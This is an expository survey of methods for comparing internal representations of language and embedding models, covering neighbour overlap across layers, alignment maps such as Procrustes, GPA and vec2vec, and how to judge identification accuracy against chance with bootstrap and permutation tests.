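In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of 10 neighbours. The three closest were the same in both layers: a report about a Swedish prosecutor, a quiz about a British baking programme and an article about Democrats' reactions to Donald Trump. The overlap may only reflect the Twitter invitations at the end of many of the shared texts.

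For the same text, layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6 of 10 neighbours. But none of the text's 10 neighbours at layer 30 of Llama were among its 10 at layer 10. Wolfram and Schein found no surface feature, such as the Twitter endings, that explained the layer 30 neighbours, though they acknowledge there may be one.

They make two claims about the models as a whole:

- Within one model, a text's nearest neighbours tend to change with depth.
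- At corresponding depths in different models, a text's nearest neighbours tend to be similar.

The claims that neighbours change with depth and that they change similarly across models are more informative together. If neighbours stayed the same throughout a model, agreement between two models could come from something obvious in the texts, and any layer would match any other. According to *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), something like this happens in iGPT, an image model whose layers all have much the same neighbour structure, so a layer of another model predicts all of them about equally well. If neighbours changed with depth but differently in every model, the changes could be accidents of training.

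In the tables, the highest scores form a band from the first layers of both models to the last. Wolfram and Schein also identified the most similar layer in the other model for each layer. In every pair of models, these matches were close to the same relative depth. The best scores were about as high in the middle layers as at either end, although the five small models of Gabriel and colleagues agreed least in their middle layers.

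Some of the overlap may come from hubs. In the ice-climbing example, a text that begins with advertising code appears in the two models' combined lists at both depths, as a hub might. Mutual k-nearest neighbours doesn't correct for hubs, so two models with the same hubs would get a higher score. But hubs could produce the band only if they changed with depth in a similar way in both models.

Some of the 276 comparisons are between models that were not trained independently. Four base models appear alongside their own instruction-tuned versions, which start from the same weights. Comparisons between models from different companies are therefore stronger evidence.

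### Corresponding layers in models of different depth

When two models have different numbers of layers, a strict layer-matching test has no right answer. For example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B is 31% of the way through the model, and the same relative depth in Gemma-2-9B would be layer 13.1.

Relative depth is also only an approximate guide to which layers correspond, because the correspondence may be uneven. In the comparison of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32, the early layers matched almost one to one, but many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to few in the smaller one. The late layers were all fairly similar to one another, so the band of matching layers was less distinct there.

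Wolfram and Schein saw this pattern in many pairs, with the first 15 to 20 layers usually matching one to one. They suggest that models of any size need a certain number of layers to parse their input, and that a small model can compress the more abstract processing that follows. This is a conjecture, since neighbour overlap doesn't show what a layer does.

To test the pattern, they replaced the single correct layer with a region, the generalised diagonal. Suppose the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one m. Layer j of the shallower model then corresponds to every layer i of the deeper model for which

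j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m.

The region runs from the layer in the same position counting from the input to the layer in the same position counting from the output. For layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, it covers layers 10 to 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The upper limit is layer 20 because 22 layers follow it, the same number that follow layer 10 in Llama. If the models are equally deep, the two limits coincide and only the layer with the same number counts.

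The region covers (n − m + 1)/n of all layer pairs, so it is much wider for some models than for others.

| Models | Layers | Layers counted as corresponding to each layer of the shallower model | Share of all layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | 32 and 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 32 and 42 | 11 | 26% |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B | 32 and 80 | 49 | 61% |
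| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-70B | 16 and 80 | 65 | 81% |

Higher scores inside the region therefore mean different things for different pairs of models. For two 32-layer models, the region contains only combinations of layers with the same number, so higher scores mean that these layers are more alike on average than layers with different numbers. For a 16-layer and an 80-layer model, only combinations of an early layer with a late one fall outside the region, so higher scores inside it show little more than that early layers differ from late ones.

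Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar diagonal by another method. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen2.5-14B, and measured the prediction error relative to the size of the true activation. The error was lowest between layers at the same relative depth, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others.

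Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model probably spreads the same kind of computation over more layers instead of adding new kinds. The evidence comes from one pair of models in the same series. The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, unlike a comparison of neighbours between whole texts.

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah, 2025) matches all the layers of two networks jointly and can divide one layer's match among several layers of the other network. The usual search picks one counterpart for each layer separately, so its results can depend on which network it starts from, and it works poorly when the networks differ in depth. With Shah's method, early layers still matched early layers and deeper layers kept their relative positions, although the method does not require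 either.

### Testing the diagonal

For every pair of models, Wolfram and Schein found that the average score was higher inside the generalised diagonal than outside it.

They first checked these differences with a one-sided t-test, which tests whether one average is higher than another. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.0000008. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

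These p-values are far too small because the t-test assumes that the scores are independent, and they are not. All 42 scores in the row for layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B depend on the same Llama activations. The full table for Llama and Gemma has 1,344 scores, but they come from only 74 sets of activations, one for each layer of the two models. Adjacent layers also have similar activations because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives.

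Wolfram and Schein then used a block bootstrap, which scrambles the table in blocks instead of score by score.

1. Treat every 5 × 5 square of neighbouring scores in the table as a block. Blocks may overlap, and they continue on the opposite side when they reach an edge, so every score has the same chance of selection.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and assemble them into a new table.
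3. Calculate the difference between the averages inside and outside the generalised diagonal.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of scrambled tables with a difference at least as large as the real one.

Scrambling keeps most adjacent scores together, which preserves the similarity between adjacent layers, but it removes the band across the whole table. If similarity between adjacent layers were enough to produce a large difference, many scrambled tables would have one too.

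For most pairs of models, none of the 100,000 scrambled tables matched the real difference. The largest p-value was 0.00484. With 10 × 10 blocks, which preserve dependence over longer distances, the largest p-value was 0.0154, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Wolfram and Schein's claim that all 276 pairs show the pattern doesn't need a correction for multiple tests. The claim fails if even one pair fails, so the pair with the largest p-value determines the result. Testing this many pairs would normally require a correction, because some would probably pass by luck.

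The bootstrap is much better than the t-test, but each 5 × 5 block preserves dependence among only five scores in a row, even though the entire row uses the same activations. All the tables also use the same 2,048 texts, so the p-values don't measure how much the scores would change with a different sample of texts.

### One neighbour instead of ten

With k = 10, two layers can score well without agreeing on the closest neighbour of any text. Wolfram and Schein therefore recalculated the table for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with other values of k, including k = 1. The scores changed, but the diagonal remained, so it was not caused by partial overlap between lists of neighbours. They show this only as a heat map for one pair of models, and their statistical test covers only k = 10.

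All-or-nothing scoring makes each result noisier, but 2,048 texts are enough to compensate. If two layers agreed on 30% of the texts, and the texts were treated as independent, the standard error would be about 0.01. With the 160 texts that Gabriel and colleagues used, it would be nearly 0.04.

### Inputs that weaken the pattern

The diagonal also appeared with film reviews and generally with other text from the web. It was weaker, or absent, for some other inputs.

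In one test, Wolfram and Schein gave English passages from books to one model and their German translations to the other. The neighbours overlapped less than when both models read the same language, and only a weak diagonal remained in the layer-by-layer similarity matrix. The middle layers were more similar to each other than to early or late layers. Shared wording can explain little of this overlap, because the models read different languages.

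Instruction tuning changed the pattern only for some prompts. On web text, Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had a strong diagonal at all depths. On prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, their later layers were much less similar. A comparison on web text alone would not have shown this difference. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the later layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, or that Google may have trained only those layers during tuning.

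The diagonal disappeared when Wolfram and Schein used 2,048 random strings, each made of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. The same strings were often neighbours in the early and late layers of different models, but an early layer of one model could match a late layer of another as well as it matched an early layer. The middle layers did not match between models.

The early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters, so strings ending in "Uc" were neighbours. Two models can therefore have high overlap because both respond to the same superficial feature, even if their layers do not correspond in depth. A study that kept only the highest score over all pairs of layers would not reveal this.

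*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) also compares ordinary language with artificial inputs, but it measures similarity with RSA, Procrustes distance and linear prediction instead of neighbour overlap. At every relative depth, models were more similar on natural sentences than on word lists, sentences containing made-up words, or lists of made-up words. This gap was larger in later layers than in the first. The measured similarity between two models at a given depth therefore depends partly on the inputs.

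## Identifying the same input after mapping one model's activations onto another's

Finding a particular text in another model requires measuring the distance from a vector in one model to a vector in the other, which neighbour comparisons never do. Two models' activations usually differ in their number of dimensions or in their axes, so the experimenter first needs an alignment map.

In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) compared face recognition networks that turn a photograph into one vector. Two of these networks, ArcFace and AdaFace, both use vectors of 512 numbers. For each ArcFace vector, they found the nearest AdaFace vector and checked whether it showed the same person. With 150 people in the pool, accuracy was 0.57%, about what guessing would give. It rose to 98.5% after they rotated the ArcFace vectors, using a rotation fitted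 on photographs of 350 other people.

The table gives a small example with three items and two-number activations.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

Model B arranges the items as model A does, but rotated by a quarter turn. Without a map, the nearest candidates to A1, A2 and A3 are B3, B1 and B2 respectively, so top-1 accuracy is 0/3. Rotating A's activations by the same quarter turn places every item exactly on its counterpart, and accuracy is 3/3.

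### Least squares

An experimenter rarely knows the right map in advance and has to fit it on inputs that both models have processed. Let X and Y be the two models' activation tables, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. Least squares looks for the table of weights W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖²,

the total squared distance between the mapped activations and their true counterparts. With enough inputs, the solution is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

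This map can rotate the activations, stretch or shrink them along some directions, and skew the axes. If both models' activations have 2,048 numbers, the map has 2,048 × 2,048 weights, or about 4.2 million. If there are fewer inputs than numbers in an activation, XᵀX has no inverse, and usually infinitely many maps fit the inputs perfectly. Usually, some map would still fit perfectly if someone shuffled the rows of Y so that each text's activation in one model was paired with a different text's activation in the other.

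A perfect score on the inputs used for fitting is therefore no evidence that two models correspond. The experimenter has to set some inputs aside, fit the map on the rest, and calculate top-1 accuracy only on those held out. Ridge regression reduces overfitting by adding a penalty, α‖W‖², to the loss. A larger α keeps the weights W smaller but makes the map fit the training inputs less closely.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

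Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same distance but allows only rotations and reflections, which do not stretch or shrink vectors. These maps satisfy WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

Kornblith and colleagues give a short derivation of the solution. For any rotation,

‖XW − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXW),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. The first two terms don't depend on W, so the best rotation is the one with the largest last term. To find it, the experimenter calculates XᵀY and splits it by singular value decomposition into a rotation, a rescaling of each axis, and another rotation, written UΣVᵀ. Leaving out the rescaling gives the answer, W = UVᵀ.

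A rotation of 2,048-number activations has about 2.1 million free parameters (2,048 × 2,047 / 2), about half as many as a least-squares map. More importantly, a rotation can't change the distance between any two inputs. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) points out that nearest-neighbour search often uses only angles and distances. If a rotation brings one model's activations close to the other's, the two models must already have arranged the inputs in nearly the same way. A least-squares map can succeed without this, for example by shrinking a direction along which only one model's activations vary widely.

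Rotations can still overfit. A rotation can map 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other 100 perpendicular vectors of that length, in any order. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular to one another, so with few inputs and many dimensions, a rotation can also match wrong pairs well. Testing on held-out inputs is therefore as necessary for rotations as it is for least squares.

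When the two models' activation vectors differ in length, the experimenter has to make them the same length first. Rubab and colleagues added zeros to the shorter vectors, which doesn't change the distances between them. The usual alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the inputs vary most and discards any information in the others.

Neither rotations nor least-squares maps are always more accurate. On the same photographs, a rotation was more accurate than least squares from ArcFace to AdaFace (98.5% against 97.6%), but less accurate from AdaFace to a third network, KPRPE (78.0% against 83.7%). *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Csiszárik and co-workers in which rotations aligned the later layers of image networks that had different starting weights as accurately as general linear maps did. In *The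 Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) fitted maps between language models on 6,000 words and compared the vectors that push each model towards producing a given word. On 300 new words, a rotated vector had 92% of the effect of one mapped by ridge regression.

### Generalized Procrustes Analysis

A study that uses least squares needs a separate map for each ordered pair of models, so five models require 20 maps. The maps may also be inconsistent, since mapping a text's activations from model A to B and then to C can give a different result from mapping them directly from A to C.

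Generalized Procrustes Analysis (GPA) avoids this by rotating every model into one shared space. With X₁ to X_M as the activation tables of M models, it looks for a rotation R for each model and a consensus table G that minimise

Σ ‖XₘRₘ − G‖², where G = (1/M) Σ XₘRₘ.

The consensus is the average of the rotated tables, so no model serves as the reference. The calculation alternates between updating the rotations and updating the average.

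1. Take one model's table, or the average of all the tables, as the first G.
2. Rotate each model's table as close to G as possible, using orthogonal Procrustes.
3. Replace G with the average of the rotated tables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total distance hardly changes.

According to *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), this procedure converges to a local minimum, which may not be the best solution overall. To map one model's activations onto another's, the experimenter applies the first model's rotation and then the inverse of the second's.

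| Method | Free numbers per map, 100 dimensions | Free numbers per map, 2,048 dimensions | Maps for five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 10,000 | 4,194,304 | 20 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 4,950 | 2,096,128 | 10 |
| GPA | 4,950 | 2,096,128 | 5 |

Procrustes needs only ten maps because a rotation also works backwards.

Mapping all the models into a shared space makes the maps consistent but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) matched translated sentences from TED talks across ten languages, using a different model for each language. On held-out sentences, average top-1 accuracy was 0.430 with a separate rotation for each pair, 0.433 with GPA, and 0.487 with generalised CCA, which extends CCA to several models. CCA rescales each model's activations so that they vary equally in every direction,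 then rotates them (*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, 2024). The rescaling probably accounts for the gain, because it lets shared directions with little variation count as much as those with more.

### Mapping without paired texts

Least squares, Procrustes and GPA can only be used if we know which activations belong to the same input. Jha and colleagues developed vec2vec to convert vectors between text-embedding models without this information. They trained it on a million passages embedded by the first model and a million different passages embedded by the second, all from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers.

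For each model, a small neural network carries its vectors into a shared space and another carries them out again. Without pairs, training cannot reduce the distance to the true counterpart, so vec2vec relies on indirect conditions:

- Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell converted vectors from real ones. Training adjusts the conversion until the discriminator can't.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged, as should one that goes to the other model and back.
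- The conversion should preserve the similarities between texts.

The conditions depend on one another. When Jha and colleagues mapped GTE to GTR, removing just one condition reduced top-1 accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00, whether it was the round trip between models, the preservation of similarities, or the discriminator in the shared space.

The vec2vec tests used 65,536 other texts, in pools of 8,192. Random ordering of a pool gives a mean rank of about 4,096. The table includes the best and worst results among the main text models, and two conversions involving CLIP, which was also trained on images.

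| Conversion | Built on the same network | Cosine similarity | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | yes | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stella to GTR | no | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| GTR to Granite | no | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Granite to GTE | no | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| GTR to E5 | no | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.88 |
| E5 to GTR | no | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.56 |
| CLIP to Granite | no | 0.74 | 0.72 | 4.46 |
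| GTE to CLIP | no | 0.62 | 0.00 | 3,233 |

Vectors from the three BERT-based models, Stella, GTE and E5, hardly needed conversion to be matched with one another, so the perfect score from Stella to GTE is not evidence for vec2vec. Converting them with vec2vec could even make matching less accurate. On patient records, GTE vectors were matched to the right E5 vector 98% of the time without conversion, but only 54% of the time with it.

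The most meaningful test is the 14 conversions between text models built on different networks, where vec2vec scored 0.82 to 1.00. The unconverted vectors, used as a baseline, scored 0.00. The other baseline was optimal transport, a family of assignment algorithms that Jha and colleagues ran on the unconverted vectors. It also scored 0.00, even though it had vectors of the same texts from both models.

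Cosine similarity alone would not have shown how much better vec2vec identifies the correct text than optimal transport. When mapping Granite's vectors onto GTE's, optimal transport reached an average similarity of 0.85 and vec2vec reached 0.87, but the correct text had a mean rank of 2,680 with optimal transport and 1.18 with vec2vec. GTE's vectors probably all point in roughly the same direction, so even an average of them is close to any target.

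Accuracy fell on texts unlike the training data. On patient records, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.60 across the same 14 conversions. For the conversion from GTR to E5, the correct match had a mean rank of 1,414, which is better than random but not good enough to identify a record.

Training was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues report the best of several training runs for each pair. They trained 15 converters, each from different random starting weights, between two models built on different networks, and only three reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. For two related models, 14 of 15 did. The published accuracies show that a good conversion exists for most pairs, but a single run may not find it. Most full runs took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

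### A linear map in ten minutes

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the neural networks with a single linear map built from rotations. The method first looks for reference points that should exist in both models even though the models were given different texts.

1. Centre each model's vectors, scale them to the same length, and divide them into 20 clusters.
2. Compare the similarities between the clusters' centres in one model with those in the other, and choose the pairing under which the two sets of similarities agree best.
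3. Describe every text by its similarity to each centre. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times and combine the descriptions, so that a few bad pairings do little harm.
4. Pair each vector in the first model with the average of the 50 vectors in the second whose descriptions are most similar. Fit a rotation to these approximate pairs.
5. Rotate the vectors, find their nearest neighbours in the second model, and fit a new rotation. Average it with the old one and repeat. A final round matches 500 clusters instead of single texts.

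An average of rotations is not quite a rotation, so the finished map can distort distances a little.

Dar tested conversions in both directions between each pair of the five main text models, again with 8,192 texts in the pool. Top-1 accuracy was at least 0.96 for all 20 conversions. It was 0.96 from E5 to GTR, compared with 0.82 for vec2vec, and 0.98 from GTR to E5, compared with 0.84. Vec2vec did better from Stella to GTR, scoring 1.00 compared with Dar's 0.96. Dar's method used about 26,000 training texts per model and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Results hardly varied between runs.

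The average cosine similarity was 0.49 to 0.71, well below vec2vec's, although accuracy was generally as good or better. Dar attributes the lower similarity partly to centring, which removes a large component shared by all of a model's vectors. This component raises the similarity between any two vectors but doesn't help tell texts apart.

The GTE and GTR pair needed 30 clusters instead of 20. With 20, the method often settled on a worse map, with accuracy around 90%. Someone without paired texts could not measure top-1 accuracy, so they might not notice that the map was worse. Dar also reports no results for CLIP or patient records, where vec2vec did worst.

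Finding a near-rotation without pairs is stronger evidence than fitting one to known pairs, because a method that isn't given the pairs can't memorise them. For these five models, much of the difference between the spaces must come from the choice of axes. The same may not hold for language models in general. According to theoretical work summarised by Murphy and Brostow, contrastive training, the method behind embedding models such as GTE and E5, determines a representation up to a rotation, while training to predict the next word determines it only up to an invertible linear map.

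### Five language models on one laptop

In an October 2026 preprint, Gabriel and colleagues tried least squares and GPA on five models that predict the next word: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B, OLMo-1B and Mamba-1.4B. They ran the experiments on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Anthropic's model Claude helped write the code, run the experiments and draft the text.

The researchers wrote 200 short texts, 20 in each of ten categories such as questions, logical reasoning and grammatical nonsense. They excluded code and non-English text from most analyses, leaving 160 texts, because every model placed those two categories far from the rest, which made the models look more alike than they were on ordinary prose. They used a second set, with new texts in the same categories, to check whether the results replicated.

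Without a map, the average nearest-neighbour agreement at the final layer was 0.324 on the first set and 0.407 on the second, compared with 0.0063 by chance. None of 2,000 random shufflings came close to the observed agreement. Categories explain only a small part of it, because two models that each picked a random text from the right category would agree about one time in 19, or 0.053.

Pairs that included Mamba agreed less than pairs of transformers in the first set (0.230 against 0.388). This gap almost vanished three quarters of the way through the models and was widest at the end. In the last layer, the arrangement of the texts' representations changed considerably, and in similar ways, in Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo, but changed little in Mamba.

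For the identification test, Gabriel and colleagues divided the 160 texts into five equal parts, fitted the maps on 128 texts and searched for the counterparts of the other 32. Each part served once as the held-out pool, in which a random guess would be correct with probability 1/32, or 0.031.

Averaged over the 20 ordered pairs at the final layer, least-squares maps scored 0.816 on the first set and 0.854 on the second. GPA, applied after PCA had reduced each model's activations to 100 dimensions, scored 0.907 and 0.928. With GPA, every pair scored between 0.77 and 0.99.

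GPA's advantage over least-squares maps probably comes mostly from its tighter restriction on the maps, rather than from the shared space. A least-squares map between two of the wider models had 4.2 million weights to fit from 128 texts, while each GPA rotation had 4,950 free parameters. The comparison changed the kind of map, the number of dimensions and the use of a consensus all at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the shared space. However, Achara and colleagues found almost no difference between GPA and separate rotations. Testing separate rotations in the same 100 dimensions would settle whether the shared space contributes to the gain.

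The pools were also small. If errors on different wrong candidates were independent, an accuracy of 0.93 among 32 texts would fall to about 0.10 among 1,000. Real errors cluster on a few difficult texts, so accuracy would fall less, but 0.93 among 32 is still a much weaker result than Dar's 0.96 among 8,192.

### The reversal in the middle layers

Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the models, the ranking of the two methods reversed, with least squares scoring 0.56 to 0.67 on the first set and GPA only 0.26 to 0.40. Each pool of 32 held about four texts from each of the eight categories, so a map that preserved only the category would score about 0.25. GPA scored barely above that in some middle layers.

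Gabriel and colleagues explain that a rotation within the 100 largest directions is far more restricted than a general linear map, and works only where the models have become alike. Their description of the middle layers suggests that dominant directions are a more specific cause of the rotation's failures. In those layers, two directions held at least 98% of the variance in the four transformers, while the two largest held only 10 to 20% in Mamba. A rotation has to carry a dominant direction over at full size, even if the other model has nothing like it, whereas least squares can shrink that direction and use the smaller ones instead.

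The least-squares scores in these layers are about 20 times chance, so both models encode much of the information that distinguishes the texts, though in different proportions. A low GPA score here therefore doesn't mean that the models encode different information.

### Texts unlike those used for fitting

Gabriel and colleagues then tested a GPA space, fitted on the eight prose categories, on new kinds of text. They used pools of ten, so chance is 0.10.

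| New texts | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Commands | 0.90 |
| Lists | 0.90 |
| Ordinary prose with many numbers | 0.81 |
| Mathematical expressions | 0.30 |
| Notation with many symbols and fewer numbers | 0.24 |

Novelty alone can't explain the failure on mathematics, because commands and lists were just as unfamiliar in form. Numbers in ordinary sentences had little effect on matching. The space seems to work for ordinary English vocabulary and fail for symbolic notation, but the boundary is uncertain because there were only ten texts of each kind.

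The failure may come from the map rather than the models. PCA keeps the directions in which the fitted texts vary, and prose may hardly vary in the directions that distinguish one formula from another. An experiment with code and non-English text supports this explanation. When Gabriel and colleagues included these texts in the fitting, accuracy on held-out examples of the same kinds rose from 0.45 to 0.84, while accuracy on the original categories fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The models' representations of code and other languages were already similar enough to match, but a map fitted on English prose did not capture this similarity. They did not refit the map with mathematics.

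### Four corrections

Gabriel and colleagues report several mistakes and false leads, which apply to most studies that use alignment maps.

They first fitted PCA on all the texts and held out the test texts only when fitting the rotations, so the PCA directions reflected the test texts too. Fitting PCA on the training texts alone lowered accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. The effect was small, but any step that learns from data, including subtracting the average, can leak information about the test texts. Rubab and colleagues therefore centred their test vectors on the training average.

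The highest scores came from the embedding layer, before any processing. GPA identified 99% of the held-out texts there, and the models' distances between texts had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.64 to 0.65 at the final layer. An average of token vectors from the embedding layer mostly reflects which words a text contains. Two texts that share words will be close in almost any model, so Gabriel and colleagues did not count these high scores as evidence of similar processing.

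GPA's accuracy increased with the number of dimensions and levelled off at 200. The plateau came from the number of texts, because 128 centred texts can vary in at most 127 directions and every dimension beyond that contains only zeros. It therefore doesn't show that the models share about 200 dimensions. Finding how many they do share would take a much larger set of texts.

The last false lead was an apparent link between a text's position in the shared space and whether Pythia answered correctly. Gabriel and colleagues gave Pythia 48 questions and checked whether it got each question and its nearest neighbour both right or both wrong. It did for 89.6% of the questions, against 50% for shuffled answers. However, Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of the 24 factual ones correctly, so the space's separation of arithmetic from facts was enough to predict the result.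 Among factual questions alone, the rate was 83.3%, against 77.3% for shuffled answers, a difference that could easily be chance. With only three wrong answers in that group, the test could have missed a real but modest signal.

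## Comparing identification accuracy with chance

Even unrelated models match some items correctly by luck. An accuracy means little until we know how many lucky matches to expect and how much that number varies.

If each of the N candidates is equally likely to be the closest to a given item, the probability of a correct match is 1/N, and the expected number of correct matches over N items is N × 1/N = 1. Two unrelated models therefore get one match right on average, whether there are 4, 160 or 8,192 items. For nearest-neighbour agreement, where an input can't be its own neighbour, the expected number of matches is N/(N − 1), or 1.006 for 160 texts.

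If the matches are also independent, the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution. For 160 items, the probabilities are as follows.

| Correct matches by luck | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7% |
| 1 | 36.9% |
| 2 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.35% |

These probabilities hardly change in larger pools, so five correct matches in a single test are fairly strong evidence of some relation. This holds even in a pool of 8,192, where five matches is an accuracy of only 0.06%.

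### Chance in the four-token example

In the worked example with four tokens, the search from A to B found two correct matches. Under the binomial model, the probability of two or more is 67/256, or 0.262. But the matches in that table are not independent, because B1 is the closest candidate to both A1 and A2 and can be the true counterpart of only one of them.

Shuffling the labels takes this into account. It keeps the sixteen distances and every token's closest candidate the same, but pairs the tokens of B with those of A at random. There are 24 possible pairings. B1 produces a correct match if its counterpart is A1 or A2, and B3 does if its counterpart is A3 or A4. Both happen in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pairings, because there are two choices for B1, two for B3 and two ways to pair the remaining tokens. The probability of two correct matches is therefore 8/24, or 1/3. No pairing gives three or four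 correct matches, because B2 and B4 are not the closest candidates for any token of A.

The other two searches from the worked example got more matches right on the same distances.

| Search | Correct | Probability under the binomial model | Probability under shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 of 4 | 0.262 | 8/24 = 0.333 |
| B to A | 3 of 4 | 0.051 | 2/24 = 0.083 |
| One-to-one assignment | 4 of 4 | 0.004 | 1/24 = 0.042 |

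The binomial model is least accurate for the one-to-one assignment, where three correct matches force the fourth to be correct. Only one of the 24 possible pairings gets all four matches right. Even this perfect score is weak evidence, and it is weaker if the experimenter tried all three searches and reported the best result.

### Multiples of chance

Gabriel and colleagues describe the nearest-neighbour agreement of their five language models as 50 times chance on one set of 160 texts and 65 times chance on the other. Chance accuracy with N texts is 1/N, so dividing an accuracy by chance gives the number of correct matches. "50 times chance" therefore means that two models agreed on the nearest neighbour of about 50 of the 160 texts.

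Accuracy expressed as a multiple of chance cannot exceed the pool size, so it is a poor way to compare studies. The table's last column gives the accuracy minus the chance level, divided by one minus the chance level, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect matching scores 1. The table includes a conversion by vec2vec, Jha and colleagues' method for mapping between models without paired texts.

| Result | Pool | Accuracy | Multiple of chance | Corrected for chance |
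|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement, second set of texts | 160 | 0.407 | 65 | 0.40 |
| Matching in the shared space, second set | 32 | 0.928 | 30 | 0.93 |
| Matching commands in the shared space | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.89 |
| vec2vec, GTR to E5 | 8,192 | 0.84 | 6,900 | 0.84 |

The result with the lowest accuracy is a higher multiple of chance than two of the others. The correction avoids this, but it doesn't make the tests equally hard, since a larger pool usually contains more candidates that resemble the right one.

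### When 1/N is the wrong baseline

The 1/N baseline assumes that each item has exactly one acceptable match. Suppose a pool of 160 tokens contains 40 copies of "the" and 120 different words, and any copy of the right word counts as correct. A random guess is right with probability 40/160 for each "the" and 1/160 for every other word, so its expected accuracy is 0.067, more than ten times the 1/N baseline of 1/160. A useless map that sends every token to "the" scores 0.25. If only the exact copy counts and the copies are indistinguishable, 1/160 is the right chance level, but a map that identifies every word perfectly has an expected score of only 121/160, or 0.76.

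Unequal classes have the same effect. Pythia got 21 of Gabriel and colleagues' factual questions right and 3 wrong, so the probability that it got two randomly picked questions both right or both wrong is (21 × 20 + 3 × 2)/(24 × 23) = 0.77. The baseline was therefore 0.77 instead of 0.5 when they compared neighbouring questions.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, used an identification test to recognise families of language models. He gave each model a token repeated twice and recorded which token it predicted next when it didn't predict the same one again. For each of 12 models, he then checked whether the model with the most similar predictions came from the same family. With 11 candidates, an average of 2.5 of them relatives, chance was 0.227. He later added seven candidates unrelated to the 12, which lowered chance to 2.5/18, or 0.139. The test matched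 10 of the 12 models correctly both times, which was 3.7 times chance with 11 candidates and 6.0 times chance with 18.

Popular answers can also raise the chance level. Models predict a few common tokens very often, so their predictions can agree by chance much more often than 1/N, which is 0.00002 for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For two versions of Pythia that differed only in whether the training data contained duplicates, Vera Zúñiga calculated that independent predictions with the same frequencies would agree 8% of the time. Replacing each prediction with a random token of similar frequency gave 14% agreement. The actual agreement was 64%, so common tokens explain only a small part of it.

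The baseline must also use the same metric as the result. Fifteen of Vera Zúñiga's 19 models were transformers, so always answering "transformer" would be right 79% of the time. He compares this figure with a balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. Always answering "transformer" would give a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

Easy candidates also make 1/N too low a baseline. If a model's activations reveal a text's category, the category alone rules out most of the pool. For example, the neighbour agreement that was 50 times chance is only six times what the categories alone would give.

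The chance baseline can be even higher for category averages. Gabriel and colleagues averaged the activations in each category, then compared how the models arranged these averages. The rank correlation was 0.808 for the eight prose categories. When they shuffled the category labels, the correlation still averaged 0.627, and about 5% of the shuffles matched or exceeded 0.808. The models agreed even on random groups of texts because they shared simple responses to features such as word length and rarity.

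### The permutation test

Listing every pairing is easy for four tokens, but 160 items have far too many pairings to list, so a permutation test uses a random sample.

1. Calculate the score with the real pairing of items.
2. Shuffle which item of model B belongs to which item of model A, leaving the activations unchanged.
3. Calculate the score again in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times. The K scores form the permutation null.
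5. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing, and call this number b. The p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1).

The shuffled data have the same hubs and dominant directions as the real data, so the test needs no assumption about them. If the models are unrelated, the real pairing is another random pairing, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. The formula adds one to both numbers to count the real pairing.

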